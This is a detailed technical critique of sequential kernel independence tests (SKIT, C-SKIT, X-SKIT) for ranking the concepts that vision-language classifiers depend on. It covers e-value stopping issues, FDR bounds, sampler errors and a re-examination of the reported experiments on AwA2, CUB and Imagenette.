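
### Shared images and stopping times

The theorem needs e-values, and a test's wealth is an e-value only if the stopping rule is valid. Hongjian Wang, Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025), in *Anytime-valid FDR control with the stopped e-BH procedure*, warn that one test's data may reveal another test's future data. In their example, a bettor starts with wealth 1, which grows by half when a fair coin lands heads and halves when it lands tails. A second stream of data shows the same tosses one round early. After the first toss, an observer of both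 streams stops the bettor if the next toss will be tails and lets the bettor continue if it will be heads. The four equally likely results are 2.25, 1.5, 0.75 and 0.5. Their average is 1.25, which exceeds the limit of 1 for an e-value's expected value, so the stopped wealth is not an e-value.

This cannot happen if each round's new data are independent of everything any test has used before. For SKIT and C-SKIT, the condition holds when the tests for all concepts use independently drawn images in the same order. It fails if each test shuffles the images separately, because the test for "stick" might use an image at step 5 that the test for "tail" will reach only at step 90. Teneggi and Sulam don't specify the order in their paper. X-SKIT avoids the problem if it makes fresh, independent draws for each concept.

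However, a common order does not fully justify the greedy procedure. The procedure searches each concept's whole path for a crossing, and the threshold that applies can depend on another concept's later wealth. "Paws" counted as crossing at step 26 only because the wealth for "tail" reached 400 at step 27. In effect, the procedure uses the highest wealth each concept reached at any step.

Tavyrikov, Goeman and de Heide (2025), in *Carefree multiple testing with e-processes*, show that such running maxima can push the FDR of e-BH above $\alpha$. They simulated two dependent wealth processes with both nulls true and found an FDR of about $1.08\alpha$. The greedy procedure still controls the FDR in their example because it makes no discovery until some concept's wealth reaches $m/\alpha$. If every null is true, Ville's inequality limits the probability of that to $\alpha/m$ for each concept,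 so the probability that any concept reaches $m/\alpha$ is at most $\alpha$. But when some concepts are important, they can meet the high thresholds first, so that the unimportant concepts only have to meet lower ones. The self-consistency theorem does not cover that case, since running maxima are not e-values.

The reciprocal of a running maximum is still a valid p-value, so dependence can inflate the FDR by a factor of at most $1 + 1/2 + \dots + 1/m$, the bound that Wang and colleagues give for badly stopped processes. For 20 concepts the factor is 3.6, which raises an FDR bound of 0.05 to 0.18. The actual inflation is probably much smaller. In a simulation with 200 correlated hypotheses, Tavyrikov and colleagues found that e-BH on running maxima kept the FDR below $\alpha$.

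The simplest way to get the proved bound is to fix one step in advance, such as the last, and use every concept's wealth at that step. Both e-BH and the greedy rule then control the FDR under any dependence and any reading order. Tavyrikov and colleagues dislike this because a concept can lose its place on the list when more data arrive. They would instead take the running maximum $M$ of each concept's wealth and shrink it to a valid e-value, for example $\sqrt{M} - 1$. A concept's wealth would then have to reach about 161,000 to pass a threshold of 400.

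### What the ranking measures

Teneggi and Sulam rank a concept as more important the sooner its test rejects, because faster rejection means it was easier to refute the claim that the output does not depend on the concept. They argue that p-values cannot always rank concepts, because p-values do not measure effect sizes and the tests for two concepts may reject at the same level. Their argument has practical support, since a conditional randomization test with 100 redraws cannot return a p-value below 1/101, so several strong concepts may tie at the minimum.

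The list ranks concepts by rejection time, which is not an effect size. Teneggi and Sulam acknowledge that the guarantees of rejection time are an open question, and no theorem limits the probability that the ranking puts two concepts in the wrong order. The FDR bound applies only to which concepts are on the list, so it would still hold if they were reordered.

Rejection time measures how easily a particular test can detect the dependence. Reyero-Lobo and colleagues interpret $\Delta$, the loss increase in their growth formula for weak signals, as an effect size. But the growth rate of an antisymmetric bet, $\Delta^2/\big(2(\sigma_1^2 + \Delta^2)\big)$, also depends on the variance $\sigma_1^2$ of the loss, so two features with equal effects can have different rejection times. If $\Delta = 0.1$ for both, wealth reaches 20 after about 30 rounds for a feature with variance 0.04 and about 102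 rounds for one with variance 0.16.

The ranking also depends on the kernel. With a very wide Gaussian kernel, all points look alike, and with a very narrow one, a new point resembles none of the earlier points. In both cases the witness is close to zero, so the bettor earns little, however strong the dependence. A bandwidth that suits the scores for "tail" may suit those for "stick" badly, which would push "stick" down the ranking.

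Nor is the ranking causal. A concept can rank high without the classifier using it, like the hospital marker on the X-rays.

### How the samplers work

SKIT swaps scores between images and needs no sampler, so its error control is exact for independently drawn images. The error control of C-SKIT and X-SKIT is exact only if their samplers draw from the true conditional distributions. Nobody knows these distributions for real photographs, so Teneggi and Sulam estimate them from a training set of images and their concept scores.

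Suppose C-SKIT has to redraw the "stick" score of an image given its 19 other scores. The sampler compares those 19 scores with the scores of every training image and gives training image $i$ the weight

$$w_i = \phi\!\left(\frac{z^{(i)}_{-j} - z_{-j}}{\nu}\right),$$

where $\phi$ is the standard normal density and the bandwidth $\nu$ determines how fast the weight falls with distance. It then picks a training image at random in proportion to the weights, takes that image's "stick" score and adds Gaussian noise. This amounts to drawing from a weighted kernel density estimate.

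To choose the bandwidth, Teneggi and Sulam fix the effective sample size,

$$n_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2},$$

at 2,000 in their experiments on photographs. If 2,000 images had equal weight and the rest had none, $n_{\mathrm{eff}}$ would be exactly 2,000. Fixing it gives every concept the same amount of data, but a large value weakens the conditioning. In the limit, all training images have equal weight and the redrawn "stick" score ignores "tail" and "paws" altogether. C-SKIT could then reject merely because sticks and tails occur together, which is the error that conditioning should prevent.

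An effective sample size of 2,000 looks large for Imagenette, one of the paper's data sets, which has 9,469 training photographs in ten classes, or about 950 per class. If the sampler uses that training set, an effective sample of 2,000 can't come from one class, and at least about 30% of the weight must fall on other classes. When C-SKIT redraws a score for a picture of a church, it would then often use pictures of things like fish and petrol pumps.

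X-SKIT needs whole embeddings, but many embeddings share the same few scores. Its sampler holds the chosen concepts at the image's own values and draws the remaining scores from the weighted estimate. It then returns the embedding of the training image whose scores are nearest to the resulting list. The classifier therefore receives only embeddings of real images, not artificial vectors unlike its training data, but the returned embedding matches the fixed scores only approximately. When the concepts are yes-or-no labels, the sampler can avoid this mismatch by picking at random among images that match exactly.

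### When the sampler is only approximately right

Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. *Localizing Predictive Concepts Encoded in Neural Representations via Hierarchical Testing* (2026) starts from an impossibility result that Shah and Peters proved for continuous data in 2020. If a test keeps its false-alarm rate at or below $\alpha$ for every distribution in which conditional independence holds, then its chance of detecting any real dependence is also at most $\alpha$. A useful test must therefore rule out some distributions in advance, and C-SKIT does so through the model-X assumption.

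How much harm does an estimated distribution do? Earlier bounds, which Reyero-Lobo and colleagues review, add to $\alpha$ the total variation distance between the estimated and the true distribution, meaning the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any event. These bounds hold for any test statistic and are often far too pessimistic. For tests based on a predictor's loss, Reyero-Lobo and colleagues prove a tighter one. With a fixed betting fraction $\lambda$ and at most $N$ rounds,

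$$\mathbb{P}_{H_0}\big(\text{false alarm}\big) \leq \alpha \exp\!\left(\lambda \sum_{n=1}^{N} a_n b_n\right) + \sum_{n=1}^{N}\delta_n.$$

Here $a_n$ is the error of the estimated distribution, $b_n$ measures how much the predictor still relies on the tested feature, and $\delta_n$ is the probability that these error limits fail in round $n$. When the null is true, the best predictor does not use the feature, so $b_n$ shrinks as the predictor learns. A poor sampler then does little harm, because the redrawn values barely change the predictor's output.

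Errors add up over the rounds. With $\lambda = 0.5$, 400 rounds and negligible $\delta_n$, a product $a_n b_n$ of 0.001 raises the bound from 5% to 6.1%, and a product of 0.01 raises it to 37%.

This protection does not carry over to C-SKIT. The e-CRT's predictor learns to predict the output, whereas C-SKIT's witness learns to tell real scores from redrawn ones, which it can do by using the sampler's mistakes. If the redrawn "stick" scores are systematically too low, the witness will detect this and the bettor's wealth can grow large even when the null is true. X-SKIT has a similar problem, and because it can generate new rounds indefinitely, even a small mismatch could eventually cause a rejection. Limiting the number of rounds reduces that risk.

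Teneggi and Sulam list the need for samplers as the first limitation of their method, and suggest that modern generative models could replace their estimates. The second is that the kernel must be characteristic, meaning it can distinguish any two distributions, as the Gaussian kernel can for ordinary numerical data. Kernels for discrete data or graphs may lack this guarantee, and the tests could then lose power. Finally, the model may represent a chosen concept poorly, or the concept may not be the most informative one for the task. If the vector for "spiculation" does not track spiculation, a rejection is evidence only about the vector, and a radiologist cannot rely on it to learn about the nodule.

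### Short lists and open-ended searches

*Localizing Predictive Concepts* objects that the 2024 method corrects for multiple testing only across a small set of concepts specified in advance. Its own method, CUTTIE, looks for groups of network units that carry information about the target. It arranges a layer's units in a tree, with strongly correlated units close together. Working from the top down, it tests whether each cluster carries information about the target beyond the rest of the layer. It tests the smaller clusters inside a cluster only after rejecting the null hypothesis for the larger one. Rejection requires a p-value of at most $\alpha|C|/M$ for a cluster of $|C|$ units in a layer of $M$. With $\alpha = 0.05$, the threshold is 0.05 for the whole layer and about 0.00017 for a single unit among 300.

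This controls the family-wise error rate, the probability of even one false rejection, which is stricter than controlling the FDR. CUTTIE also replaces the sampler with regressions. It predicts both the target and the cluster's scores from the remaining units and checks whether the prediction errors are correlated, so its validity depends on the quality of the regressions.

The researchers applied CUTTIE to a network that predicts, from DNA sequence, which stretches of DNA are accessible in different cell types of the zebrafish embryo. People can't recognize a regulatory motif (a short DNA pattern that proteins bind to) in a heat map, so it helps to know which units deserve further analysis. The researchers identify the concepts after selecting the units, by matching the patterns those units detect with known motifs. When the test uses unit activations, it concerns the measured target, not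 the network's prediction, so a selected unit may hold information that the network never uses. A second version uses relevance scores to find units that the predictions rely on.

A short list is not a problem for a radiologist who already has a concept in mind, such as spiculation. Teneggi and Sulam keep lists short so that people can take them in and different users can choose their own. Longer lists would delay detection surprisingly little. With 1,000 concepts, the first wealth threshold rises from 400 to 20,000, and "tail" would reach it at step 45 instead of 27. The sampler is the bigger obstacle, because few training images have scores similar to a given image's on all 999 other concepts.

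A short list must still include every concept the user tried. If someone tests 20 concepts, finds nothing and tries 20 more, the thresholds should account for all 40. Madras, Wang and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) address this problem for open-ended searches in *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*. They used language models to look for patterns in other models' behaviour, such as an image generator favouring cats of a certain colour or a chatbot writing longer recipes in French than in English.

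Without statistical testing, the search methods had estimated FDRs of roughly 0.4 to 0.95. Madras and colleagues then used half of each method's queries to find candidate patterns and half to test them, converted the p-values to e-values and applied e-BH at $\alpha = 0.1$. The estimated FDR fell to around the 0.1 target, though it was higher on some tasks, possibly because some of the generated hypotheses were invalid. The methods also made 36% fewer true discoveries on average.

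Part of that loss occurs because e-BH requires an upper limit on the number of hypotheses before the search begins, and a high limit raises every threshold. The researchers' method, DISCO, uses the number actually tested. This could normally invalidate the FDR guarantee, since the number tested may depend on the evidence. In its basic form, DISCO therefore gives the search only a coarse range for each e-value, stops testing a hypothesis once its e-value is high enough or it has had a set number of rounds, and adjusts the final e-BH level to account for the information that still leaks to the search. In the experiments, DISCO made more true discoveries than the other methods with an FDR guarantee at the same target level.

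## What the experiments found

Teneggi and Sulam first ran their tests on simulated data, where they knew the correct answers. They then used three collections of photographs, where they could only compare the results with human annotations or check whether different models gave similar rankings.

### Simulated concept scores

The first simulation has no images, only three made-up concept scores. $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ are independent normal variables with means 1 and −1, and $Z_3$ is $Z_1$ plus normal noise. The output is

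$$Y = S(u) + \epsilon, \qquad u = \beta_1 Z_1 + (\beta_2 Z_2 + \beta_3)\,Z_3,$$

where $S$ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\epsilon$ is a little noise. If $\beta_2 = 0$, the output is independent of $Z_2$ and the global null is true. If $\beta_1 = 0$, $Z_1$ still rises and falls with the output because it is linked to $Z_3$, but it adds nothing to the other two scores, so the conditional null is true. The local null is true for $Z_2$ in any case where $Z_3 = 0$, because $Z_2$ affects the output only through the product $Z_2 Z_3$.

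Teneggi and Sulam ran each test 100 times with up to 1,000 samples. The tests rejected a true null hypothesis in fewer than 5% of runs, and they rejected a false one sooner when the dependence was stronger.

The result about speed is more useful than the one about false alarms, because Teneggi and Sulam have no theorem about how soon their tests reject, and the simulations are the main evidence. A theorem already limits false alarms, and 100 runs are too few to check that limit closely. Even a test with a false-alarm rate of 8% would reject five times or fewer in 100 runs about 18% of the time.

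C-SKIT never rejected the null hypothesis when it used a linear kernel, whatever the value of $\beta_1$. Teneggi and Sulam attribute this to the fact that a linear kernel cannot distinguish some distributions. With this kernel, C-SKIT compares only averages of products of the output and the scores. But in this simulation those averages generally differ when $\beta_1$ is not zero, so the real cause may be tiny payoffs. For $\beta_1 = 0.2$, the average payoff is at most about 0.002. Even a bettor who staked everything in each of 1,000 rounds could expect the logarithm of wealth to rise by only about 2, which corresponds to a wealth of about 8, and the test rejects only when wealth reaches 20.

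Teneggi and Sulam wrote the simulation themselves, so they could sample from the exact conditional distributions. The results therefore show how C-SKIT and X-SKIT perform with a perfect sampler, which nobody has for photographs.

### Counting coloured digits

The second simulation tests a trained network. Each image is a four-by-four grid of coloured handwritten digits. The number of red threes takes one of two values. The higher value has a probability of 0.9 if the number of orange threes times the number of green fives is at least 3, and 0.1 otherwise. The number of green fives depends on the number of blue zeros, while blue twos and purple sevens have no connection to the red threes.

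Teneggi and Sulam trained a ResNet18, a standard image network, to count each kind of digit. It was right more than 99% of the time on new images. They then tested whether its count of red threes depended on the other digits.

SKIT ranked blue twos and purple sevens last at every sample size from 100 to 1,600. C-SKIT's ranking was less stable. With 100 samples, it placed blue twos above green fives, although only the green fives matter. With a linear kernel, C-SKIT again rejected almost no null hypotheses.

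For individual images, X-SKIT correctly found the number of green fives important when the image contained one or two orange threes. When there were none, the product was zero however many green fives there were, and X-SKIT kept false alarms at the intended level. Teneggi and Sulam compared this with Grad-CAM, which draws a heat map of the pixels behind a prediction and highlighted only the red threes. They argue that such a map could mislead users because it does not show the dependence on green fives, which in a real application might be a sensitive attribute such as a person's sex or skin colour.

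But Grad-CAM may well have given the better account of how the network counts. The other digits predict the number of red threes correctly only 90% of the time, so a network with more than 99% accuracy must be using the red threes themselves. X-SKIT rejected the null hypothesis because, in images with orange threes, the number of green fives is correlated with the number of red threes. The output does depend statistically on the green fives, but as with the hospital marker on the X-rays, this is not evidence that the network uses them.

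### Eight vision-language models

The remaining experiments use zero-shot classifiers built from eight vision-language models: three versions of CLIP, two of OpenCLIP (an open-source counterpart), FLAVA, ALIGN and BLIP. The results date from 2024, and a brief search found no repeat of the experiments on newer models. As of July 2026, ML Anthology, an index of machine-learning papers, listed no later paper by Teneggi.

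Teneggi and Sulam used a version of Kendall's tau to measure how similarly two models rank the same concepts. It is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones, and it gives more weight to disagreements near the top. If all pairs counted equally, a value of 0.5 would mean the two models put 75% of pairs in the same order.

The table shows averages with standard deviations. The F1 score measures agreement with human annotations, and the X-SKIT results are for tests that hold one other concept fixed.

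| Photographs | Method | Rank agreement | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AwA2 (animals) | SKIT | 0.50 ± 0.20 | 0.65 ± 0.11 |
| AwA2 (animals) | C-SKIT | 0.46 ± 0.17 | 0.57 ± 0.11 |
| AwA2 (animals) | PCBM | 0.36 ± 0.22 | 0.53 ± 0.14 |
| CUB (birds) | X-SKIT | 0.81 ± 0.14 | 0.93 ± 0.15 |
| Imagenette | SKIT | 0.51 ± 0.21 | none |
| Imagenette | C-SKIT | 0.54 ± 0.19 | none |
| Imagenette | PCBM | 0.45 ± 0.21 | none |
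| Imagenette | X-SKIT | 0.59 ± 0.21 | none |

The tests' rankings agree across models somewhat better than those of the PCBM, the sparse linear model fitted on concept scores. Teneggi and Sulam conclude that different models may depend on concepts in similar ways. However, the differences in agreement, about 0.1, are smaller than the spreads of about 0.2, and the paper doesn't test whether these differences could be due to chance. Agreement also doesn't show that the rankings are accurate, since the rankings for all eight models could be wrong in the same way.

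### Animals and the chance level

Animals with Attributes 2 (AwA2) contains 37,322 photographs of 50 species. Its annotations describe species rather than individual photographs, so every photograph of a zebra counts as having "stripes". Teneggi and Sulam used the ten species that the models classified best. For each species, they tested the ten most frequent attributes and ten absent ones chosen at random. For the giant panda, the present attributes include "furry" and "paws", and the absent ones include "flippers" and "plankton".

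The original classifiers, which SKIT and C-SKIT test directly, were right 99.50% of the time on average, compared with 95.11% for the PCBM.

To compute the F1 score, Teneggi and Sulam counted each method's ten highest-ranked attributes as the ones it listed as important. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of listed attributes that are present) and recall (the share of present attributes that are listed). Since ten attributes are listed and ten are present, precision, recall and F1 all equal the share of the top ten that the animal has.

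Someone who picked ten of the 20 attributes at random would get five right on average, for an expected F1 of 0.5. SKIT's score of 0.65 means it got an average of 6.5 out of ten right, compared with 5.7 for C-SKIT and 5.3 for the PCBM. Averaged over ten species, a random picker's score would have a standard deviation of about 0.036. Even if the eight models are so similar that they count as one, SKIT scored about four standard deviations above chance, C-SKIT about two, and the PCBM less than one.

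The PCBM's score may be even lower. The preprint's appendix lists its F1 for each of the eight models, and these scores average 0.49, which is no better than chance. The published version still gives 0.53. For SKIT and C-SKIT, the individual scores do average to the reported figures, so one of the PCBM's numbers is probably wrong. SKIT also did much better on some models than on others, scoring 0.75 for two of the CLIP models but only 0.55 and 0.57 for the two OpenCLIP models.

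The same appendix lists the elephant's 20 attributes for the dalmatian, including "tusks" and "tough skin". If this is more than a copying error in the table, the experiment used the wrong annotations for one of its ten species.

A larger problem is that an attribute's presence in an animal is an imperfect guide to whether the classifier's output depends on it. A photograph can hardly show that a lion is "old world", and the model's vector for that phrase may not track anything relevant. Absent attributes can matter too. Pictures with a high score for "coastal" probably get a low output for "zebra", so SKIT would be right to reject, but ranking "coastal" highly lowers its F1 score. For C-SKIT, redundancy is also a problem. Zebras have hooves, but the score for "hooves" may add nothing to the scores for "quadrupedal" and "grazer", in which case C-SKIT should not reject.

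Teneggi and Sulam used the ten highest-ranked attributes because most attributes had rejection rates above 5%. The error guarantees cover the set of rejected hypotheses, but that set would have done little to separate present attributes from absent ones. The modest success in the table comes from the ranking, which the guarantees don't cover.

### Birds

CUB-200-2011 (CUB) has 11,788 photographs of 200 kinds of bird. Each photograph is annotated for 312 attributes, such as "has orange bill". Teneggi and Sulam ran X-SKIT on 100 photographs. For each photograph, they tested 14 attributes: the seven present ones that best distinguish the species from other birds, and seven absent ones chosen at random.

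Teneggi and Sulam used the human annotations as concept scores, so the sampler could draw photographs whose annotations matched. They ran 100 tests for each attribute, each time holding a random set of other attributes fixed, and called the attribute important if more than 5% of the tests rejected the null hypothesis.

With one other attribute held fixed, X-SKIT reached an F1 score of 0.93, while calling all 14 attributes important would give 0.67. With four attributes held fixed, the score fell to 0.88. Teneggi and Sulam expected a decline, because one more attribute changes the output less when the test already accounts for several others.

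The choice of attributes made the task easier. Fixing a distinctive attribute restricts the draw to birds much like the one in the photograph, which should raise the classifier's output. Fixing the absence of a rare attribute excludes few birds and barely changes the draw. X-SKIT thus had to distinguish attributes likely to have a large effect from attributes likely to have almost none.

Using human annotations also makes the models more likely to agree. All eight models had identical concept scores and drew from the same matching photographs, so their rankings could differ only through their classifiers' responses. The experiment can't show whether a model's own vector for "orange bill" captures orange bills, because X-SKIT never used that vector.

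Teneggi and Sulam did not compare X-SKIT with another method because they regard it as the first to provide local explanations in terms of concepts. However, they cite two earlier attempts at this, one of which combined LIME with TCAV.

### Imagenette and the "fishing" example

Imagenette has 13,394 photographs in ten classes that are easy to tell apart, such as churches, parachutes and English springer spaniels. It has no concept annotations, so Teneggi and Sulam used SpLiCE, which describes an embedding as a weighted sum of a few concept vectors, to choose 20 words for SKIT and C-SKIT. They removed words that overlapped with class names, such as "gasoline", which shares "gas" with "gas pump". The original classifiers were right 98.99% of the time on average, compared with 95.85% for the PCBM.

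On Imagenette, each model computed its own concept scores, and X-SKIT had to use the estimated sampler. X-SKIT's rank agreement was 0.59, far below the 0.81 for birds. The text of the published paper gives 0.71 for Imagenette, but according to the preprint, that figure is the share of concepts on which two models agree about whether the concept is important.

For each of 20 photographs, X-SKIT tested the ten words that SpLiCE weighted highest and the four that the PCBM weighted lowest. Some words with a low PCBM weight were important to the prediction, and some with a high SpLiCE weight were not. For example, "fishing" had little weight for the class "English springer", but X-SKIT found it important for a picture of a dog in water.

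A concept can therefore matter for one image but perhaps not for its class. However, the low PCBM weight does not establish that "fishing" is globally unimportant, because the weight belongs to a different model. The rejection also doesn't indicate whether "fishing" raised or lowered the output. One of Imagenette's ten classes is the tench, a fish, so if the sampler holds a high score for "fishing" fixed, it may draw many embeddings of tench photographs. "Fishing" would then be important because it lowers the output for "English springer".

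Teneggi and Sulam had no annotations to check these explanations against. When they wrote the preprint, they planned to compare the rankings with human intuition in user studies but had not yet done so.

### What averaging 100 tests does

To produce their rankings for photographs, Teneggi and Sulam repeated each test 100 times and ranked concepts by average rejection time, counting a failure to reject as the maximum time. Averaging removes much of the random variation caused by the order in which the images arrive, so a user who runs each test once will probably get a less stable ranking than the published ones.

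The repetitions also share images. Without reuse, 100 runs of C-SKIT with up to 800 photographs each could require 80,000, more than twice the number in AwA2 and about six times the number in Imagenette. A chance correlation between a concept and the output in the available photographs can therefore recur across runs. A high rejection rate then indicates that the result is repeatable on this collection, which is weaker evidence than 100 fresh samples would provide.

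Calling a concept important when its estimated rejection rate exceeds 5% is also noisy. If tests of an unimportant concept reject at a true rate of exactly 5%, there is about a 38% chance that more than five of 100 runs will reject, even if the runs are independent. Requiring at least ten rejections would reduce that chance to about 3%. The chance of more than five rejections is also lower if the true rate is well below 5%, as it may be after the correction for multiple concepts. At a true rate of 2%, it is about 1.5%.

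For X-SKIT, each repetition also draws a new random set of concepts to hold fixed, so the 100 tests don't all test the same null hypothesis. With 14 concepts and one held fixed, there are 13 possible sets. If a concept mattered given only one of those sets, and X-SKIT always detected it, the null hypothesis would be rejected in about 8% of tests, which is enough to call the concept important. With four held fixed, there are 715 possible sets, and 100 tests can cover at most 14% of them.

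Teneggi and Sulam could have avoided the arbitrary cut-off by averaging each concept's final wealth over the 100 runs, instead of counting rejections, and applying the FDR procedure to the averages. This works because the average of several e-values is itself an e-value, even when they come from overlapping images. For X-SKIT, a rejection would then mean that the concept matters given at least one of the sets drawn.
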